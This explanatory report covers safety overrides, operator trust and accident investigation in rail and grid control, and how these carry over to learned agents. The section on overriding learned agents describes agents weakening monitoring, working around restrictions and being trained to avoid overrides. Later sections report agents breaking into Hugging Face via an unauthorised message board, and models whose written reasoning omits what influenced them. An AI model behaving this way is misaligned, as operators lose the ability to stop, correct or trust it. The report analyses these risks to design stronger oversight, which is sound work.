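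The panel also made the westbound route hard to see. On the neighbouring section, setting a route lit up the track in yellow. On the section where the trains collided, the track stayed dark, and a small light showed that the block signals were locked but not for which direction. On such lines, a 1984 instruction had required equipment that shows the permitted direction with arrows and makes the signaller press buttons to change it. But existing signal boxes had to add it only as far as money allowed, and the one at Bad Aibling never got it. The investigators concluded that this equipment would have helped to prevent the accident.

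The rulebook gave detailed procedures for dealing with faults, but no first step for checking whether a fault existed. The signaller had also been playing an online game on his phone, and the investigators could not determine whether he would have forgotten the route if he had not been playing.

The signaller realised his mistake in time and made two emergency calls, but he pressed the wrong button both times. The calls reached people such as track workers and neighbouring signallers, but not the drivers. A call on the correct button could have prevented the collision. Signallers had practised the correct call every year, but usually in calm conditions. The investigators saw no convincing reason for having two buttons.

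A counter recorded every use of a substitute signal. It showed 12 uses at this signal box in about three months, including the two for the eastbound train, and the investigators found an explanation for each of the other ten. The record therefore gave no warning that staff were misusing the signal. Staff used it only about once a week between them, so each person had little practice with it.

The substitute signal had a few technical conditions, but none checked for a train coming the other way. According to the investigators, only Germany and Austria let signallers use such a signal freely without also requiring drivers to go slowly or be ready to stop within the distance they can see. The investigators recommended adding operating or technical restrictions, and suggested blocking the signal whenever a train has permission to leave in the opposite direction.

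Soon after the accident, Railway Gazette pointed out that every technical system needs an override in case it fails, and that protecting the override could add ever more complexity and cost. This objection is reasonable if the interlocking has failed, because the information needed for the extra check may then be missing. At Bad Aibling, however, the interlocking was working and had that information. An article on System Bahn, a German railway website, argues that safety must come before smooth operation. If rare fallback procedures noticeably disrupt traffic, the article says, the railway has too many faults and should fix those.

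Slower running alone might not have prevented this collision. It would have given the eastbound driver more time to react, but the westbound driver had a clear signal and no reason to slow down. Blocking the substitute signal would have stopped the eastbound train at Bad Aibling.

### The Schäftlarn collision

Six years later, a driver near Munich cancelled a correct emergency stop. On 14 February 2022, the driver's suburban train left Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn station, passed a signal at stop and hit a stationary train. One person died, ten were severely injured and 47 had less serious injuries.

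The train had PZB, a German train protection system that checks trains at particular points along the track. The same investigators' report, *Train collision at Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn station on 14/02/2022* (2025), found that the system worked correctly and stopped the train shortly after the signal, before it reached danger. The rules then required the driver to call the signaller. Instead he cancelled the stop and drove on.

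PZB had already stopped the same train once on its way into the station, and the driver had continued without calling the signaller that time too. He probably thought the next stop had the same harmless cause and did not realise he had passed a signal at stop. The investigators counted the design of the on-board equipment as a factor. Different trains displayed automatic stops in different ways, although a properly trained driver could interpret the displays correctly. The equipment also let the driver continue without first contacting the signaller.

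The investigators had recommended looking into a technical solution in 2015, after drivers had repeatedly failed to call. They knew of no direct technical measure taken in response by 2022. Industry associations had argued partly that another system would eventually replace PZB and make such a mistake impossible, so railways relied on training and other organisational measures. After the collision, the investigators recommended changing the equipment so that drivers have enough time to think and follow the rules before they can continue.

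DB Regio, the train's operator, now lets drivers cancel an automatic stop only when the train is standing still. Drivers must also fill in a form stating what caused the stop and how the signaller approved further travel. In February 2025, Germany's Federal Railway Authority decided to try non-technical measures first and to consider technical ones if those were not enough.

A form makes the rule harder to forget and gives the company something to check. But the driver may not send it until the next station, after the train has moved. A device that kept the brakes on until the signaller released them would prevent that, but it would need a fallback for when the radio failed.

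European train control has a similar rule. After a train makes an emergency stop for passing its end of authority, the driver may continue in the same direction only with a formal instruction from the signaller, according to the European Railway Agency's *Trip / Post Trip (TR)*.

At Bad Aibling and Schäftlarn, the automation was right, and the people who overrode it believed the situation was routine. An independent check before the train moved would probably have revealed the mistake in both cases.

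### Trains that drivers could not restart

On 9 August 2019, trains around London stopped, and many drivers could not restart them because the manufacturer had deliberately removed their ability to do so. At about 4:52 p.m., several generators disconnected from Britain's grid at almost the same time, probably after a lightning strike. The frequency fell from 50 Hz to a low of 48.8 Hz and stayed below 49 Hz for about 33 seconds. Automatic load shedding cut off 931 MW of demand and about 1.15 million customers, according to a presentation by Bialek (2019).

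Most trains kept running, but two types of Siemens electric train shut down within a fifth of a second of the grid frequency reaching 49 Hz. The Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) records 29 of these trains as locked out. Drivers restored seven, and the other 22 had to wait for a technician with a laptop.

Counts of the affected trains vary. The regulator concluded that 30 trains needed a technician. RAIL's *Software prevented GTR Desiro City's from being reset* gives the train operator's figure of 60 trains that shut down, and Bialek reports that drivers restarted half of those within ten minutes. The regulator's total may leave out many of the trains that drivers restarted quickly.

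The trains differed because Siemens was installing a new software version across the fleet. A driver could clear the shutdown on a train with the old version by resetting the battery system, but only a technician could clear it on a train with the new one.

Siemens had good reason to make the change, because drivers used the battery reset for many kinds of fault and might not know which kind they had. If the equipment had shut down because of damage, restoring the power could cause a fire or an electric shock. Siemens therefore listed the conditions that a driver should no longer be able to clear, and included low grid frequency.

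Low frequency did not belong there, because nothing on the train was damaged. The shutdown protected the signalling from electrical interference that the train might produce while the frequency was too low. The train could have restarted by itself once the frequency recovered, and Siemens told the regulator that the original design did so at 49.5 Hz.

The designers also seem to have overlooked how many trains would stop together. A damaged component usually affects one train, which one technician can deal with, but low frequency affects every train with the same software at once. The operator sent out 18 technicians immediately and more within the hour, but some trains were hard to reach, and staff had to evacuate passengers from some of these onto the tracks.

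The disruption cancelled 371 trains, and another 220 ran only part of their journey. Normal service resumed within 24 hours. The software had worked as designed, and the regulator found no breach of the rules that would justify enforcement. Siemens agreed to change the software so that low frequency no longer caused a permanent shutdown, and to check the rest of the list.

Drivers should not always be able to restart a train, since Schäftlarn shows what can happen when they can. Who should clear a stop depends on its cause. A brief power supply fault can clear itself, a passed signal needs the signaller's agreement, and damaged equipment needs a technician.

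### Watching automation that usually works

An operator has to notice that the automation is wrong before overriding it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes both harder. Designers automate the easy work and leave people to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching for something that rarely happens, and they lose skills they no longer use. As a result, they have to take over in the hardest situations with little practice.

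Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested some of this in *Impact of Automation* with six experienced signallers from a large London signal box. Each worked on a simulator of their usual area in three ways. In one, a program set the routes from the timetable and resolved conflicts between trains. In another, trains followed fixed routes automatically unless the signaller changed them. In the third, the signaller set every route by hand. Each run lasted 30 minutes, and the researchers closed a platform at a busy station halfway through.

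The signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a scale from 1 to 9. The simulator scored how well the trains kept to the timetable, and an observer noted what each signaller was doing.

| Average result | Automatic route setting | Fixed automatic routes | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Workload after the closure | 3.7 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Timetable score | 85% | 82% | 75% |
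| Time spent sitting back and watching, per 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | 20 seconds |

Even after the platform closed, signallers had less work with automation than without it. But with automatic route setting, their workload doubled when the platform closed, because they suddenly had to take a much more active part. They performed about as well with fixed routes, with no statistically significant difference in score, so the simpler automation provided most of the benefit.

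The signallers also used electronic reminders to limit the program, which was not the main method its designers had intended. A reminder placed on a signal stops anyone setting a route over a closed section of track. The signallers spent several times as long placing reminders with automatic route setting as in the other runs, although the same platform was closed in all of them. Balfe and colleagues explain that reminders are an easy way to force the program to make the right decision.

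The results are rough because the experiment had only six people and short runs. It also did not measure how often the program made a wrong decision, so it cannot show how reliably signallers would catch one.

In *Understanding is key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied signallers' trust in automatic route setting by observing experienced staff in four signalling centres for 90 minutes and giving them a questionnaire. Laboratory studies had mostly found that trust depends on how reliable and competent the automation is, but these signallers' trust depended most on how well they understood it. If this also applies to learned agents, signallers might find an opaque agent harder to work with than automatic route setting, even if the agent made fewer mistakes.

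Operators can trust automation too much as well as too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a program's output without checking it enough. FirstEnergy's operators showed something similar in 2003, when they believed their screens over several correct telephone calls. The signaller at Bad Aibling made the opposite mistake when he overrode the signalling system's correct refusal. Training operators to be more suspicious of automation would reduce the first kind of error but probably increase the second, so they need a way to tell when to trust it.

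In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) developed a way to study how operators use such recommendations in grid control rooms. Their test tool used a neural network to recommend actions when losing a piece of equipment would push a simulated grid beyond its limits. They measured how long the user took, how much the user changed on the grid and how far the grid remained outside its limits. Questionnaires covered trust and workload, and a chest sensor recorded heart rate variability, which tends to fall as mental effort rises.

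The test had only one participant. It helped show what developers could learn from the method, but it provides no estimate of how often operators would accept bad advice. To estimate that, researchers would have to plant wrong recommendations among the good ones. If operators caught all 29 of 29 planted errors, the result would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that they catch at least 90% of such errors.

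Even that result could be misleading, because errors would be much rarer in service than in the test. The grid agent in the earlier example makes one bad decision in 10,000, or about one every 35 days. An operator who spent 30 seconds reviewing each decision would need 2.4 hours a day. At that error rate, a test would need about 290,000 recommendations to include 29 errors. Researchers would therefore have to make errors much more common, which would also keep the operators more alert than they would be in service.

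EPSF points out that a person cannot review an alert that an inspection system never raised. The same limit applies here, so the operator also needs a separate contingency analysis that raises its own alarms.

### Overriding a learned agent

Conventional overrides are designed for controllers that do not work around them. If a signaller places a reminder on a signal, automatic route setting stops using that signal, and nothing in the program searches for a way around the reminder.

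Learned agents may not be indifferent to being overridden. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that some of their agents had weakened monitoring or worked around restrictions during routine tasks. A control-room agent that had learned to get a job done could similarly try to avoid an override that prevented it from finishing.

Training can also unintentionally reward an agent for avoiding overrides. Suppose developers train a dispatch agent to save money, and operators can cancel its actions. One action saves $1,000 an hour, but operators cancel it 60% of the time, so on average it saves $400. Another saves $500 and operators almost never cancel it, so training will favour it. This is good if operators cancel the first action because it overloads a line. But training would also favour the second action if it overloaded a different line that the operators' screens do not show.

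Leaving cancelled actions out of the score creates another problem. The $1,000 action would count only when nobody cancelled it, so it would appear to save the full amount every time, and the agent would keep proposing it. A policy trained in a simulator without operators has no incentive to avoid overrides, but it has not been trained on the situations that follow them.

Limiting a learned agent is less reliable than limiting a conventional program, because the agent may not have learned to respect a new line limit. A language-model agent may likewise fail to follow a restriction in its instructions. Engineers therefore have to enforce the important limits outside the agent, with automatic checks that can block its actions.

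Manual dispatch can fail more subtly. Suppose two cheap plants send power to the city over the same lines. An operator worried about the lines orders one plant to produce 20 MW less. An agent trained to keep costs down might raise the other plant's output by 20 MW, leaving the flow on the lines unchanged. A conventional program could do this too, if it still had the old limit on that flow. But engineers can predict this from the program's equations and tell operators to change the limit instead. With a learned agent, they would have to discover such responses by testing.

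The most important override is the one that stops the agent, and it must not depend on the agent's cooperation. If the stop button only sends the agent a message, the agent could misread it, delay or carry on. A better design puts a small, separate program between the agent and the power plants. This program normally passes on the agent's instructions, but when an operator presses stop, it blocks them and passes on the conventional dispatch program's instructions instead. The agent should have no access to this program, its settings or its logs, and no other way to send instructions to the plants.

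Operators should test the switch regularly while the agent is working, because an unused switch could fail unnoticed, like the routine in the standby computer at Tsuen Wan. They should also decide in advance who may turn the agent back on. After a brief loss of data, the operator on duty could do so. After an unexplained action, engineers should first find out what happened, and the grid company should be able to manage without the agent until they do. NERC wants operators to have the final say, but they don't really have it if nobody can run the grid without the agent.

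A railway can run fewer trains while staff work by hand. A grid company cannot reduce demand without cutting people off, but it can leave wider margins. In the city example, operators could hold the remote plant at 150 MW instead of 200 MW. This would cost an extra $1,500 an hour, but if one line tripped, the other line would still have 50 MW to spare. With that room for error, operators could make fewer adjustments.

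They would also need enough trained people. If an agent lets one operator do the work of four, the company has to find three more when it switches the agent off, perhaps in the middle of a storm. These operators will be out of practice unless they regularly run the grid without the agent, in a simulator or on quiet days. American rules already require drivers on automatically driven trains to keep practising manual driving. If several grid companies use the same agent and it develops a fault, all of them will need their extra staff on the same day, as the stranded trains in August 2019 all needed technicians at once.

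## Software changes, records and accident investigation

The trains that drivers could not restart in August 2019 were running a new software version. An approval covers only the version the assessor examined, so after a change somebody has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. When something goes wrong, investigators also need to know which version was running and what data it had.

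### Changing approved railway software

Under the EU regulation on risk assessment, a company first decides whether a change that affects safety is significant. It considers how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and whether staff could monitor its effects and undo it. It must also take recent smaller changes into account, so it cannot avoid scrutiny by splitting a big change into smaller ones. A significant change needs the full risk assessment, including review by an independent assessor.

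CENELEC's *Cross-functional Software Standard for Railways* (2022), a draft of EN 50716, makes a similar distinction. An existing system has to meet the whole standard only after a major modification. For minor changes, only the maintenance clause applies. Developers save a lot of work by calling a change minor, so the assessor checks whether they have judged its nature and scope correctly.

Engineers then trace what the change could affect and verify those parts again. The proof for the small junction, for example, has 12 checks, three for each of the four steps. If engineers rewrite the rule for releasing a route, they must repeat the three checks for that step. The other nine still hold because they do not depend on the release rule.

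The standard has a separate clause for site data. If a railway adds a siding at a station with a Solid State Interlocking, the core program stays the same and engineers recheck only the station's data. SafeCap can repeat all its proofs in minutes, so engineers who use it don't need to trace the effects of the change within the data.

Security updates are harder to fit into this process. They are often urgent, but under CENELEC's draft, developers should test, validate and approve safety-related software before any update.

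### Changing grid software

The security standard CIP-010 requires North American grid companies to record a baseline for each important control system, listing its operating system, installed programs, open network ports and security patches. Someone must authorise every change to the baseline. Staff must identify the security controls it might affect, and check afterwards that those controls still work. For the most critical systems, they must first try the change in a test environment, or in the real one with precautions. They must also look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

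Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* (2025) calls the baseline requirement in CIP-010-4 well established. A successor, NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024), reached its final draft in April 2024.

These checks are about security, so an update that broke contingency analysis could pass them if every password and firewall still worked. The company needs its own acceptance tests to catch that. The baseline also leaves out site data, so if somebody changes a line's rating from 200 to 260 MW, the installed software still matches the baseline.

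### The Cambrian Coast event

In October 2017, trains in Wales ran without seven temporary speed restrictions, although nobody had changed the software. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) published its findings in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019).

The line uses the European Train Control System and has no lineside signals. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train its permission to move and its speed limits. Whenever it restarted, it kept the permanent limits in its memory but lost the temporary ones, so a separate server had to send them again.

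Shortly after 11 p.m. on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year when a situation arose that its programmers had not foreseen. This time the server did not resend the restrictions. The signallers had to compare the restrictions on their screen with a printed list before letting trains run. The two matched, because the screen was still showing data from before the restart.

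The next morning, three trains used the line and their drivers reported nothing. At about 10:02 a.m., a fourth train went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. The restriction was there to give people at a level crossing enough warning of an approaching train. There was no accident, and the driver reported a fault with the cab display.

### What the safety justification left out

The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed the server to SIL 2, although the speed limits needed SIL 4, and relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. The check could do this only if the screen received its information independently of the upload, but a single part of the server's program handled both. When that part stopped, the radio block centre received no restrictions and the screen received no corrections. The server monitored its links to the radio block centre and the screen, but not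 this part of its program.

Nobody had written down that the two paths had to be separate, so the programmers probably did not know. The hazard analysis required the screen to match the radio block centre, but the validation test for the screen did not include a failure inside the server.

The safety argument also depended on a similar server that Ansaldo was developing for a French high-speed line. Ansaldo analysed the differences between the French and Welsh versions, an approach that requires the French version to be finished and shown to be safe. However, the French design was still changing, and there was no safety case for the server as a product because the French customer had not required one.

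The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, noticed that it had seen no full assessment of the French version and gave this issue its most serious rating. It closed the issue after Ansaldo sent it a review by the French railway. Later, the French project moved temporary restrictions into memory that survives a restart, while the Welsh line kept the old design. The French project made the change so that track maintenance staff would not have to confirm restrictions for the signallers, but it also removed the danger.

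### The missing records

Staff lost the best evidence while trying to get the trains running again. On the support engineer's advice, a technician deleted the server's database so that staff could enter the restrictions by hand. New entries then overwrote the server's event log. Neither company had told staff what to save, and this data had never been useful before.

Few of the original design records could be found either, so Hitachi, which had taken over Ansaldo, had to reverse-engineer the server. Its engineers built a replica in France and reproduced the failure by stopping the suspect part of the program. No other fault they tried matched what had happened. They also found that a corrupted database entry could stop that part. RAIB considers this the probable cause but could not confirm it without the database.

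RAIB recommended that Network Rail, which owns the line, adopt a mandatory procedure for buying safety-critical software and get better at learning from software failures. It also recommended that Hitachi review its safety processes and provide a technical fix, and that both companies make sure data is preserved for future investigations. ORR (2021) recorded that the recommendation on preserving data had been implemented, and Stewart (2023), writing for the same regulator, closed the recommendation on Network Rail's buying procedure.

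Since May 2022, more than four years after the event, the radio block centre has kept temporary restrictions when it restarts (Stewart, 2024). Network Rail tested the fix, but the tests were a minor part of the case for the software, which relied on compliance with the European development standards. The case for a learned component could not rely on those standards in the same way.

### What EPSF wants from learned components

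French railways report more than 20,000 safety events to their safety authority every year. EPSF wants investigators to be able to analyse events involving learned components too, and its 2023 note proposes several conditions:

- The component stops learning when it enters service, so that investigators can restore the version involved in an event.
- A robust recorder, like an aircraft's black box, stores the component's inputs for long enough.
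- Investigators can replay the event to find out whether the component failed.
- If it did fail, they can explain that particular output, even if they cannot explain the whole model.
- The company monitors whether the component stays accurate as cameras age or a new windscreen changes the colour of the picture.

EPSF does not specify where in the system to record. Recording raw camera images lets investigators check the software that prepares them for the model, provided they have also kept that software. Recording only the model's input makes replay simpler but could hide a fault earlier in the chain.

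It is also hard to know how long to keep records. On the Cambrian line, the database could have become corrupted at any time in the 22 days since the previous restart. A train camera that takes ten 2-megabyte pictures a second for 16 hours a day would produce about 25 terabytes in that time. A grid agent that reads 10,000 measurements every four seconds would produce less than 44 gigabytes.

A specialist team can spend months investigating a railway accident and bring in outside experts. But someone has to decide quickly whether a component might have caused the accident, because the railway may need to stop using every identical one.

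### Replaying a bad decision

Suppose a language-model agent controls dispatch for the city with two lines. The wind has dropped, so an operator lowers each line's limit from 200 to 180 MW and sends the agent a note. The agent still orders 200 MW from the remote plant. An hour later one line trips, and the other has to carry 20 MW more than its limit.

To replay the decision, investigators would need these records:

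| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, including its parameters | Another version might act differently |
| The agent's instructions and any notes it keeps | They can change its behaviour without retraining |
| Every input, with its arrival time | A measurement may have arrived late or not at all |
| Every request to another program, and the result | The same request today could return a different result |
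| Random seeds and other settings for choosing words | Some of the agent's choices are partly random |
| Hardware, software versions and how the server grouped requests | They affect rounding |
| The agent's orders, and what operators and equipment did next | Investigators need to compare the replay with real events |

The random seed is the starting number from which a computer generates its "random" choices. If it starts from the same seed, it makes the same choices again.

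The investigators first replay the decision unchanged, and the agent orders 200 MW again. The records show that it had asked for a contingency analysis and received a result calculated with the old limit. When the investigators replace this with a correct result, the agent orders 180 MW, so the outdated result contributed to the mistake. They then restore the outdated result and run the replay 100 times with different seeds. If the agent orders 200 MW in 30 of the runs, the original decision was not a rare outcome.

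The replay does not explain why the agent sometimes prefers an outdated calculation to an operator's note. In a conventional program, an engineer could find the rule that gives one priority over the other. The investigators would have to test separately whether the agent would ignore other notes, such as one about a damaged transformer. They would also need a grid simulation to find out what a different order would have done.

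### Can a language model repeat itself?

Even with the same seed, a language model may not give the same answer twice. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then develops differently.

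In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked one model the same question 1,000 times, with the software set to always pick the most likely word, and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that the grouping of requests no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. A grid company that runs its own model could therefore make exact replay possible, but it usually has no control over the calculations in a vendor's shared service.

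Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, argues that AI systems are hard to reproduce because their behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies as well as the model. A replay may not recreate the agent's original output, so that output is worth storing too.

### What the agent says about its reasons

A language-model agent often writes out its reasoning before it acts. Suppose the dispatch agent wrote that the wind would soon pick up, so the line could carry 200 MW. The investigators can test this explanation by removing the wind forecast and replaying the decision. If the agent still orders 200 MW, it did not need the forecast to reach that decision.

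*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar test. Researchers added hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the figures may not apply to newer ones. But an investigator would need similar evidence about the agent in question before treating its written reasoning as a reliable account.

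Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that researchers disagree about how much this can reveal. Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, who helped develop the view of neural networks as black boxes, now thinks most of their individual units are readable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes this.

### An investigation without the model

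In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online store of AI models and data, during an experiment. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not find out until a week later. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July.

The investigators had far better records than RAIB did. Redwood Research reports that OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. These helped the investigators establish that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face.

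However, the investigators could not run the main model involved, according to their report as quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. There are good reasons to lock away a model that has attacked another company, but doing so prevented the investigators from replaying its decisions or testing what would have changed them.

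According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For a deeper investigation, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to find out how they influenced the model. This could help explain why an agent prefers an outdated calculation, but it requires retraining the model, which usually only the developer can do.

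### Retraining and vendor updates

When investigators find a fault in a neural network, developers cannot trace the effects of correcting it as they could for a changed rule, because the same parameters contribute to many different decisions. If a neural network controlled the small junction, engineers would have to recheck all 16 states whenever it was retrained, even if the retraining was meant to correct its decision in only one.

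Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a language model on one subject can change its behavior on others. They gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards, it gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. A developer who chose what to retest by the subject of the training would have tested only programming and missed these answers.

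Developers therefore need to rerun the whole test set after every retraining. This may be practical, because the company can keep the approved version unchanged while computers test the new one. The signal reader in the earlier example needed about 129,000 approaches without an error. If the company has stored 100 pictures of each approach, a computer that processes 1,000 pictures a second can repeat the test in less than four hours.

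This is a good reply for signal readers, but developers who keep retraining until a version passes may end up with one that passed by luck. Suppose they produce 20 versions that are all slightly too unreliable, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The assessor should therefore ask how many versions failed, and keep some tests hidden from the developers.

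Stored tests are also less useful for a grid agent because recorded power flows do not respond to its actions. The company would have to rerun its simulations and then repeat live trials like those in Texas, which took months. Stored tests cover only situations that someone had recorded by the time the company assembled the set.

Freezing an agent has its own drawback, because the grid keeps changing while the agent stays the same. Fixing the parameters is also not enough to freeze an agent, since one that saves notes from earlier shifts can change its behaviour every day without retraining. Those notes resemble site data, but a change to a station's data affects only that station, while one new sentence in an agent's notes could affect any of its decisions.

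Vendor updates can cause the same trouble as the French server. A grid company that adapts a vendor's model may argue that the original is safe and test only its own changes. That argument fails if nobody properly assessed the original, and it becomes outdated when the vendor replaces that model. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, a new version might not even appear in the list of software installed in the control room. The company could detect some updates by asking the model the same questions every day and comparing the answers, but this works much better if an unchanged model always gives the same answers.

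### What utilities can reconstruct today

In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, Wilden (2026) reports one expert's judgement that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what actions it had taken or why. Wilden also reports that utilities use AI for jobs such as forecasting demand and prioritising maintenance, but that outputs they cannot audit are holding back wider use.

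A utility may also depend on its vendor for the evidence. Piernot argues in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that an organisation required by EU law to explain an automated decision, such as refusing a loan, often does not hold the records it needs. Before a rented agent controls anything, the utility's contract should therefore give both the utility and investigators access to the logs and the exact model version.

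## Machine learning in control rooms and the rules it meets

By the end of 2026, grid and rail operators were using learned systems mainly to make forecasts and advise staff. There is very little public evidence of a learned system that sends commands to a main-line railway or a transmission grid without a person's approval. Some tools that operators call AI contain no trained model. They search through possible actions by calculation, which makes their suggestions easier to check.

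| Operator | What the software does | Stage | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, Texas | Forecasts battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers | In use by August 2025 | Operators |
| California ISO | Language-model agents check requests to take equipment out of service | In use by 2026 | Reviewers |
| TenneT, Netherlands | Shows options for sending power along other lines | In use by 2025 | Operators |
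| Grid companies in Germany and Belgium | Proposes circuit breakers to open or close | Trial in May 2026 | Planners |
| State Grid Jiangsu, China | Proposes voltage settings for generators | Prototype, 2019 to 2020 | Unclear |
| Deutsche Bahn, Germany | Suggests new routes for delayed trains | In use on some suburban lines | Dispatchers |

### Forecasts and error detection in Texas

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools. One predicts how much energy the state's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers that can quickly change their consumption. Both update hourly and forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, as well as a day and a week ahead. The main forecast averages the predictions of seven fairly simple machine-learning models. A neural network adds a separate forecast for some extreme weather.

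People act on a forecast, even though it does not operate any equipment. Suppose the tool shows that batteries hold 1,000 MWh, enough to supply 500 MW for two hours. If they hold only 600 MWh, they will run out after 72 minutes at that output.

Forecasts are also the easiest learned outputs to check, because staff soon learn the true figure. Each two-hour forecast gives them 24 predictions to compare with what happened, and they can measure the error separately for storms, evenings and hot days. Advice is harder to check, since nobody sees what would have happened if the operator had acted differently.

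ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors in market prices. Most pricing anomalies came from wrong data entering the dispatch program, and some could go unnoticed for more than six months under the existing written rules. The new tool looks for unusual inputs and prices using both ordinary statistics and learned models. Machine learning is promising here because a false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time, and a missed error leaves ERCOT no worse off than before. But a model trained on the database may classify a wrong line rating as normal if it has been there for years.

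ERCOT lists a learned system for real-time optimisation only as a possibility. The calculation that finds the cheapest secure dispatch takes so long that ERCOT has to limit how many cases it studies, and machine learning might speed it up. The obstacles include incomplete and scattered data, staff trained in power engineering rather than machine learning, and security standards that make cloud computing hard to use. ERCOT attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what the models do.

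Planning is an easier place to start, because engineers have time to check the results. Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working on machine learning for studies of new grid connections.

### Language models that check outage requests

The California Independent System Operator (California ISO) uses language models for work closer to real-time operation. Owners of power plants and lines must submit a request before they take equipment out of service for maintenance, and the control room's studies rely on those requests. In August 2003, MISO's state estimator produced a bad result because one line outage was missing from its grid model.

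Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan of the California ISO describe the pilot in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*. It used a tool from the software company OATI that looks up operating procedures and similar past requests, flags anything unusual and recommends what to do next. The tool cites the documents it used so that staff can check them. The two writers specify that the tool only advises and operators make the final decision.

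OATI divided the work among several agents so that its engineers could test each one separately, Latitude Media reports. One agent, for example, picks out keywords from outage reports that engineers would otherwise read in full. OATI then planned to test the agents in parallel and add them to the outage software step by step.

Khuhro writes in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the California ISO's agents for analysing outage requests were in production by 2026. The ISO receives more than 500 outage requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment every day, from an area covering much of the western United States. Analysts spend about 40 hours reviewing each day's outages. The agents analyse more than 500 requests in under eight minutes each night, and reviewers see the results when they start work.

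People still review the requests, so it would be wrong to conclude that the agents cut 40 hours of work to eight minutes. Khuhro, a senior vice president at OATI, does not report how much time the agents save or how many faulty requests they miss.

The California ISO could measure how often the agents miss faulty requests. If they caught all of 300 known faulty requests, the ISO could conclude with 95% confidence that they miss no more than about 1%. If one request in 100 is faulty and 500 arrive each night, collecting 300 faulty ones would take about 60 nights. During that time, analysts would have to review every request without seeing the agents' results, because they might otherwise look less carefully at requests the agents had passed.

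Other language-model assistants are at an earlier stage. In *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) present eGridGPT, an assistant from a US government laboratory. They suggest such models could help estimate conditions where the grid has few sensors and match alarms to possible responses. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission also funds AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. This funding shows that the government wants to develop such tools but is not evidence that they work.

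Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested an assistant on a simulated copy of the Greek transmission grid. The language model chose which conventional programs to run, and separate software blocked unapproved actions. In 590 runs covering 118 tasks, the main model chose the right programs 96.5% of the time and completed the task 93.7% of the time, so it failed in about one run in 16. An operator might accept that failure rate from an assistant if the failures were obvious, but a controller that failed so often would be unusable.

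### Tools that suggest switching actions

When a line is at risk of overloading, a grid company can pay one power plant to produce less and another to produce more, which is called redispatch. It can also open or close circuit breakers so that power takes a different path. Switching costs almost nothing, while managing congestion cost Germany €2.9 billion in 2024, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026).

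The French grid operator RTE has encouraged research on this problem through its Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, in which software agents try to keep a simulated grid running. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes the winner of a 2022 competition. The winning agent uses a neural network to pick out promising switching actions and a search program to test them several steps ahead in a simulator. On a test grid with 118 substations and 186 lines, the method cut average redispatch by 60%.

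The developers also built a control-room demonstration that monitors the grid and shows the operator several suggestions, one of which the operator confirms before the software carries it out. The 60% figure, however, comes from a simulated grid on which the agent acted alone. Operators who rejected some of its suggestions would probably save less.

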